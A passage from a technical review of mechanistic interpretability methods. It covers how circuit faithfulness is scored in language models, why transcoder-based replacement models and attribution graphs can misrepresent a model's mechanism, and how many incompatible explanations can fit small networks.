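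This reply keeps the definition but makes it very weak. If every map is allowed, a network that adds correctly implements both carrying and separate paths for the digits, so we can't use the definition to tell which way it adds. We would need to restrict the map, and the theorem doesn't establish which restrictions are right. But requiring new predictions gives researchers a way to compare restrictions. If they use a map to find a carry variable in two-digit sums, they can check whether the same variable predicts the model's mistakes on three-digit sums.

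## Circuits that reproduce a model's answers

An interchange intervention tests an algorithm that researchers already have in mind. Often they have only observed a behaviour and want to know which parts of the network produce it. They pick out a circuit, ablate the rest of the network and calculate a faithfulness score, but a circuit can score well while working differently from the model.

### The indirect object circuit

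The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how GPT-2 small predicts this word. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such prompts, it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time.

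They traced the computation backwards from the output with a method they call *path patching*. For each head, they changed only what it sends directly to the output, using its value from a similar sentence about three unrelated people. Changing any of three late heads sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then searched in the same way for the heads that influence those three, and continued back towards the input. The main groups they found are:

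- *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John" and record where the name appeared before.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John", the subject.
- *Name mover heads* copy the name they attend to into the output, which is now usually "Mary".

Together these carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

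The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group, the negative name movers, makes the right name less likely. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find another group, made up of eight backup heads. When they ablated all the name movers, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over the copying. The circuit also needs the MLPs, which the researchers left running. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated.

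Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

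### How researchers score a circuit

A language model's raw score for a token is called a *logit*. GPT-2's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that mention three different people. These averages keep the information that a name comes next, but not which name. With only the circuit intact, the average difference was 3.10, or 87 percent of the original.

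Many researchers now subtract a baseline first, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, applies the same formula to the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. The score $f(C)$ is 0 if this difference is the same in the circuit $C$ as in a fully ablated network, and 1 if it is the same as in the full model.

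A circuit can also score above 1, for instance if it leaves out heads that push against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on what the circuit is for, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. Both look at a series of circuits $C_k$, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that the circuit retains:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

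A high CPR means the circuits do the task well, while a low CMD means they behave like the model, however well the model does the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CMD for researchers who want to explain the model's full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

The score also depends on how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the indirect object circuit in several reasonable ways. They ablated whole heads or single connections, and replaced the original activations with averages or with values from another sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below 0.

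These choices partly determine what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace activations with zero, they also remove the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that supply it. If they use averages instead, that information remains and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Miller and colleagues conclude that neither method is right in general, because researchers can use them to answer different questions.

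An average can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100 percent although it is wrong about both prompts. If we calculate each prompt's percentage before averaging, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Miller and colleagues found that the choice to average before or after calculating percentages changed the real circuit's score substantially, and that its scores on individual prompts varied widely.

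A high score therefore shows only that, with certain replacement values, the circuit can roughly reproduce the model's average preference on one type of prompt. The model may still use other parts, and the circuit's parts may do something different when the rest of the model is running.

Wang and colleagues had already tested whether their circuit was missing parts of the model's mechanism. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, a circuit with only one of them can score perfectly. They therefore ablated the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two logit differences stayed close when the researchers removed a random selection of heads or a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging selection, the logit differences differed by up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's original logit difference. They also tested a simpler circuit without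 the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the fuller circuit's was off by 0.46, even though the fuller circuit included more of the heads that the model uses.

### Mistakes that the circuit doesn't make

The three-step algorithm always gives the right name, but in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that was always right would agree with the model 99.1 percent of the time but explain none of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts GPT-2 got right and those it got wrong.

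They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits found by automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes. EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from how small changes affect the output. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three methods are designed to match the model's own output probabilities, including its mistakes. The table gives the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit.

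| Circuit | Faithfulness score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong | Agreement when the model is right by a similar margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit is right whenever its answer differs from the model's wrong answer. The 26-head circuit therefore gave the right name in about 85 percent of the cases the model got wrong.

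One possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when they only slightly prefer one answer over another, so a small disturbance can change the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a correct answer that the model had preferred by about the same margin. The last column shows agreement on those correct answers. The gap narrows, especially for EAP-IG, but all four circuits still reproduce the correct answers far more often than the mistakes.

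On other tasks, small margins explain much more of the gap between a circuit's agreement with correct answers and with mistakes. For example, one circuit for science questions in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80 percent of the model's correct answers and 54.9 percent of its mistakes. But it matched only 46.7 percent of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the mistakes. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced mistakes slightly more often than correct answers. The failure on indirect objects therefore does not hold for circuits in general.

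Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 outputs, each from a particular head at a particular position, to the 26-head circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions with a similar structure raised agreement on mistakes to 41.3 percent at most. Making the circuit favour the repeated name raised it to 20.4 percent, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

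Some of the restored heads carry information about the object that changes hands. After "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 ranks "Courtney" above "Sara", while the original circuit gives "Sara". In the larger circuit, information from the word "bone" changes the output of the S-inhibition heads, and the name movers then copy "Courtney". Replacing the information from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The three-step algorithm leaves out the object, even though the object affects which name GPT-2 chooses.

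### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Automatic methods use scores like these to choose among millions of possible circuits, so a misleading score can lead them to the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often its answer matched the model's. For one task, comparing years, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid answer.

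They did this for four automatic methods and four tasks, including indirect objects. When they filled in the rest of the model with values from another prompt, the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss from choosing by score was small, between about 0.9 and 2 percentage points. With only 100 prompts in each set, chance may account for some of these reversals. Matching probabilities is also a slightly different goal from matching answers, because a tiny change in probability can change the answer when two answers are almost equally likely.

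Other replacement values did far more damage. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits without a search method, by swapping parts in and out of published ones. On the year-comparison task, replacing activations with zero reversed the order in 53.4 percent of pairs, and the circuit with the higher score then did 25.5 points worse on average.

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call *context distortion*. The heads in a circuit still compute as usual, but some of their inputs have been replaced with averages, zeros or values from another sentence. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs even if it describes the model less accurately.

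To test this, they selected 100 reversals that appeared on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals that the full model would have sent them. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that gave the better circuit the higher score, and the correction also held on the second set of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the available groups of signals was enough.

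This is good evidence that the replacement values contribute to the wrong rankings. It doesn't give researchers a better score, because the search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair and needed only one to work. The restored signals may also contain information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

The measure of which circuit is better is also limited, because it is based only on outputs. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the model's answers without using the model's mechanism. Their results show that the score can be a poor guide to behaviour, but not how often it leads to choosing a circuit with the wrong mechanism.

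### Circuits for behaviour that the model lacks

Some researchers train transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, hoping the circuits will be small enough to understand. They find a circuit by *pruning*, which means learning which neurons and other units to keep so that the model can still do a task with as few as possible. The resulting circuits are often small and easy to interpret, but tests published in 2026 suggest that pruning can produce mechanisms the model doesn't use.

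One task was to continue sentences that opened with a "when" clause, using "she" if the clause was about Rita and "he" if it was about Leo. A circuit of about 10 units could do this. The researcher then changed the targets to nonsense, so that the right continuation was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95 percent accurate, and although it was larger than the first, it had only about 30 units. A circuit's high accuracy on a task therefore doesn't prove that the model had a mechanism for that task.

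Some units also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. In one circuit, a unit had negative activations on female names and almost none on male names. In the full model, the same unit had positive activations on male names. Another unit separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. In a third case, an attention head that normally attends to the person's name gave every word equal attention after pruning. The circuit still worked because the units left in that head responded almost only to names. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

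The last test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the pronoun to Leo, or by choosing the opposite of Mia's gender. These rules give different answers if Mia is replaced by Peter. The full model got 81 percent of such same-gender prompts right, so it can't simply be using the second rule. Many of the circuits failed almost completely on them. Results on the original prompts, where 77 of the 100 circuits did well, did not reveal this problem.

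These findings are about pruning and don't show that training with few nonzero weights is a bad idea. The tests mostly replaced activations with zero because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. Averages might have produced circuits closer to the model, but with around 100 units even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

### Harder tests for a circuit

Replacing everything outside a circuit at once lets large errors cancel. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, while two components outside it contribute 5 and −5. Setting both components to zero leaves the lead at 3, so the circuit seems complete. Setting only the component that contributes 5 to zero changes the lead to −2, and the model gives the wrong name.

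One remedy is to ablate a different random selection of the outside components on each run. A stricter version uses an optimisation program, called an adversary, to find the selection that does the most harm. Researchers use this method in parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into simpler parts. An adversary that can choose a new selection for every input can exploit random noise and break even a correct circuit, so it needs limits. One possible limit is to require the same selection for a whole batch of inputs.

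These tests make it harder to leave out important components, but they don't check claims about what the remaining components compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that does. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. That part's activation on an input that starts with 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation on one that starts with 8. Causal scrubbing makes every such swap that the hypothesis allows, working back from the output to the input. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before, whereas interchange interventions are usually meant to change the output.

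Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis about what the model's main heads compute, with details of how two of them work, preserved 88 percent of the model's performance. Adding details about a third head reduced this to 72 percent. The researchers also studied induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. This simple account preserved only 35 percent of performance. A more complicated account, which for instance let the heads match three words in a row instead of one, preserved 86 percent.

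A false hypothesis can still pass scrubbing. Suppose a network should say whether two binary digits differ but always returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. Someone claims that it returns the second. Scrubbing holds the second digit fixed and replaces the first with a random one. The network is still right half the time, so the false claim gets a perfect score. Comparing individual answers instead of averages would expose the error. Redwood Research also warns that a hypothesis can look too good if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers. It proposes letting an adversary add whatever details change the result most.

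Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes is easier and catches different failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend always reporting agreement on mistakes and on correct answers separately. They consider this a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. One of their own experiments shows that agreement can rise without any change inside the circuit. When they added a fixed correction to the score of each answer option for a circuit in a small Qwen model, agreement on mistakes rose from 38.5 to 62.8 percent, and agreement on correct answers rose too.

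Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, wrote in a later review that it is somewhat annoying to implement and "makes your explanations look bad", which he thinks is because the explanations are bad. The indirect object circuit got only mediocre results. He now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models larger than toy models, and thinks researchers should judge their methods by how well they work on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that at least one explanation, an account of modular arithmetic in a small network, had held up quite well under scrubbing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also single out this account.

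## Replacement models that reach the same outputs by other steps

The parts of a network that make up a circuit are often hard to interpret, so some researchers train a more readable substitute for the network's MLPs and study that instead. But the substitute can produce the same outputs by different steps, and the usual training method sometimes rewards it for doing so.

### Training a transcoder

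A *transcoder* takes the same input as an MLP and is trained to predict the MLP's output. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active on any one input. Researchers call the units features and label them by looking at the text that activates them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed how to trace circuits with transcoders.

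Training makes the sum of two terms as small as possible. For a single layer, the version that Ameisen and colleagues use comes to

$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i\rVert\, a_i\big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the transcoder's output $\hat{y}$ and the MLP's output $y$. In the right-hand term, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the pattern the feature adds to the output, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, each clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the loss. Training therefore favours solutions that reproduce the MLP's output with few active features, but neither term compares the transcoder's steps with the MLP's.

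Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature can add to the output of its own layer and every later layer. The largest one they trained for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token.

Swapping every MLP for the transcoder's predictions gives a *replacement model*. The 18-layer model and its replacement agreed on the most likely next token for 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded any that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this model was relatively small. Errors build up because each layer of the transcoder reads activations that earlier layers have distorted. Agreement can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on different prompts, though both figures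 measure only outputs.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They keep the attention patterns from the original model's run and the factors it used to rescale its activations. They also correct each layer's output by adding whatever the transcoder missed.

The corrected model gives exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, so the correction is 3. If a change to the input raises the MLP's output to 12 but the transcoder's prediction only to 7.5, the corrected model still adds 3 and gives 10.5. The exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models respond alike to changes in the input.

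With attention fixed, the effects of features on one another add together. An *attribution graph* uses arrows to show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for saying a D, an A or a G in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG".

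Each correction appears in the graph as an *error node*, which stands for the part of an MLP's output that no feature reproduced. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't explain where its value came from. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with odd spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

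Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. When Claude chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how Claude selected the correct date, because that happened when the model computed where to attend, which the graph leaves out.

### A transcoder that memorises a data point

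Olah built a toy model to show how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism for even a single layer. The true layer replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using two units per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the true solution.

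Olah then repeated one data point, $p$, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. This feature would be correct if the original layer had also memorised $p$, but the original layer treats $p$ like any other input.

An invented version with three nonnegative numbers shows what can go wrong. One feature has the activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and adds this amount to all three outputs. Each number also has its own feature, which for $x_1$ is $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.6(x_2+x_3))$. Olah's transcoder likewise adjusted its separate features to stay off on the repeated point.

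| Input | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |

This transcoder gives the correct output for the repeated point and for any input with only one number above 0. If nearly all the training data consists of such inputs, its reconstruction error will be small.

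The sparsity term explains why training leads to this solution. The true mechanism needs three active features on $p$, which add about $3\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty, while the memorising feature adds only $\lambda$. If $p$ makes up 5 percent of the data, memorising it lowers the average penalty by $0.05 \times 2\lambda$, or $0.1\lambda$ per input. This reduction grows with both the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty. Olah varied both and found that their product determined whether memorising features appeared.

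### Matching local derivatives

Outputs on $p$ can't reveal the mistake, but small changes to $p$ can. A layer's *Jacobian* is a table of its local derivatives, which say how fast each output changes as each input changes. At $p$, the Jacobians of the true layer and of the invented transcoder are

$$J_{\text{true}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

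Each output depends only on its own input in the true layer, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. Olah therefore added a training penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two layers' Jacobians, the tables showing how much each output changes with each input. In this example the penalty would be 6, one for each entry that should be 0. Calculating full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so Olah compared how the two layers respond to small changes in random directions, which gives the same penalty on average. Comparing Jacobians also works better than comparing weights, because reordering a layer's neurons changes its weights but not its Jacobian.

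The penalty removed the memorising feature, although the separate features for the three numbers remained slightly off. Olah calls the results preliminary and gives two reasons for caution. A transcoder could match the network's derivatives artificially by using barely active features with large weights, which change the derivatives but add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain small traces of those other things, which a readable transcoder should leave out.

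In real models, transcoders match the Jacobian poorly. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match in the 18-layer model seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger, even though larger ones usually reconstruct outputs better. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured a similarity of about 0.3 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, where 1 means the two Jacobians are proportional. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that copy single neurons of the original MLP. The other features, which also tend to vary between training runs, reached only about 0.05 alone. The blurring Olah describes may explain part of the mismatch, but it doesn't explain why these other features add so little.

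Shabalin and Piotrowski also built replacement models from the MLP's own most active neurons, followed by a small trained correction. These reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely. So some of what a transcoder learns to reduce its reconstruction error makes little difference to the model's behaviour. This is a reason to trace circuits in neurons directly, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does.

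Transcoders still recover some real structure. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a model with known true components. The patterns that transcoder features write had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct activations.

### Two steps turned into a lookup table

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a small network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when two inputs differ, so the answer is true only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

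The network does this in two layers. Its first layer calculates

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and its second layer calculates

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a and d are 1 while b and c are −1, then $e$, $h$ and $i$ are all 1. If d changes to −1, $h$ and $i$ both fall to 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It learned to reproduce the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected inputs in which a pair matched, and set the corresponding values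 to zero.

An intervention distinguishes the real network from the transcoder's circuit. If we take the input for which $e$ and $h$ are 1 and set $e$ to 0 between the layers, the real network gives $i = 0$. In the transcoder's circuit, $i$ doesn't depend on $e$, so the circuit implies that $i$ stays at 1. Transcoders trained separately for each layer didn't make this mistake. The one for the second layer read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real layer does.

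The sparsity term penalizes the shortcut lightly because it uses the length of all of a feature's output patterns joined into one vector. If a feature writes a pattern of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9}$, or 3, whereas nine separate features would have a total length of 9. And since tanh never exceeds 1, a single feature can't add more than $\lambda$ to the penalty, however many layers it writes to.

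The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove the discount, but they hadn't tried this. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

The same researchers looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. The first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When they trained ordinary transcoders for all the layers together, every layer had a similar number of active features, so the imbalance doesn't simply come from GPT-2's activations.

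They then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders that other groups had trained. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all contributions to the output came from features in the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

The two kinds of graph also differ in how they represent Gemma's recitation of the MIT licence, a standard text for free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the cross-layer graph, this looks like pure memorisation, with the relevant features connected almost directly to individual words. The other graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with features for forms of "sell".

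The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing these features made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. This is good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's choice of verb form, but the researchers admit they can't be sure which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit.

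A short path can also be accurate, since several layers may only be strengthening the same concept, and combining them into one feature makes a graph easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". Ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. They acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misses part of its mechanism.

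Researchers could distinguish the two cases by blocking what an early layer passes to a later one. The behaviour should continue if both layers only strengthen the same feature, but break down if the later layer needs an intermediate result from the early one. The researchers know that blocking the link breaks their hand-built network, but they haven't run this test on a language model.

Two other studies suggest that cross-layer features may differ from a model's own parts. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron. They call this result preliminary.

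Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that favour years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder also had features that favour later years, but some worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one contributed only when the starting year was 1711. These narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. But Goodfire chose the features using only the 1711 prompt, which may have made narrow ones more likely to appear.

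### How closely the steps have to agree

Olah points out that a transcoder can't depart very far from the original model, because it has to match the original's state after every layer, not just the final output. To sort the list 3, 1, 2, one algorithm might pass through 1, 3, 2 and another through 2, 1, 3. If both had to produce the same list after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm.

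Matching a network's intermediate values is a strong reason to trust a replacement model more than a model trained only to copy final outputs, but both toy models show its limits. In the absolute-value example, the transcoder matches the layer's output on the training data but not on other inputs. In the XOR example, the cross-layer transcoder matches every intermediate value on every possible input, but it is wrong about which values cause which because it produces some of them from the wrong sources.

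In addition to matching states, Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

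Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with every further layer. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, especially with the largest transcoders. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level.

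Some of the successful tests are also less informative than they seem. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C. With attention fixed, the arrow from A to B already measures the direct effect of A's output pattern on B. Suppressing A in the original model removes that same pattern, so B is almost certain to fall. Measuring C is a real test, because whether C falls too depends on how the original model responds to the change in B.

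The results also depend on the choice of intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. They often have to push features well below zero. In the "DAG" example, setting the feature for saying an A in the middle of the acronym to the negative of its normal value had little effect on the output, but setting it to five times that negative value had a clear effect. They suspect that they need such strong interventions because their features capture only part of each mechanism. These tests therefore support the general direction of the paths they examined, as in Claude's addition, but not every arrow in a graph.

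### Circuits that agree on every input

A wrong mechanism matters most obviously when it leads to wrong predictions off distribution. Researchers found this problem in simplified models before anyone traced circuits with transcoders. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets such as "([]{})", then compressed the numbers that determine where the second layer attends from 32 dimensions to as few as four.

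On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The compressed numbers still showed whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but had lost finer distinctions that the original needed.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend to only one position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original. Although these experiments simplified attention and not MLPs, they show that a simplified model can closely match the original on familiar inputs and still lead people to overestimate or underestimate the original on unfamiliar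 ones.

In an online discussion of the XOR result, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network would give different outputs, and suggested values other than 1 and −1. For example, if $a = 0.5$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e = 0.5$, $g = 1$ and the real network gives $i = 0.5$. Nothing in the transcoder's training requires it to give the same output. The reader added that unfaithfulness matters only if it makes a circuit give wrong predictions about behaviour off distribution.

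One of the researchers liked the proposed test but disagreed that faithfulness is the same as correct prediction. Two models could both multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. They would give the same answers but use different circuits.

A difference in the steps two models take is real even if no input reveals it, because an intervention can. A model that calculates 3 × 4 by repeated addition passes through 3, 6 and 9 before reaching 12. If someone changes the 9 to 10, the answer becomes 13. A model that looks up 3 × 4 in a memorised table has no running total to change.

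The reader's position is reasonable for someone who only gives a model inputs and reads its outputs. If two circuits agree on every input, that person loses nothing by believing in the wrong one. But nobody can test a language model on every input, so evidence about its steps, such as whether $i$ falls when someone sets $e$ to zero, can help even this person decide how far to trust a circuit on untested inputs.

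## Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

*Underdetermination* means that incompatible explanations fit all the evidence considered. In a language model, this could be due only to a lack of evidence, since nobody can try every prompt or every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025) therefore studied networks small enough to check every candidate, and still found many explanations that passed the tests.

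### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a small neural network to compute XOR and tested two search strategies on it. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes them, one strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it, while the other starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network.

For the first strategy, they searched the circuits that can be made by keeping some neurons and connections and removing the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits, which still gave the right answer on every input. They then counted the logic-gate readings of each one. Each reading is a way to divide a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s and assign the neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, that fits those values. The circuits averaged 535.8 readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one network.

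For the second strategy, they considered only two candidate algorithms. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". They looked for ways to map an algorithm's variables to neurons, and counted a mapping as perfect if the network and the algorithm agreed after every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect mappings.

The number of explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. It fell when a network learned several tasks at once, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare parts. In part of a larger network that classifies images of digits, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits that passed the tests.

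Not all explanations in such a count have to conflict. Consider an invented network with two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

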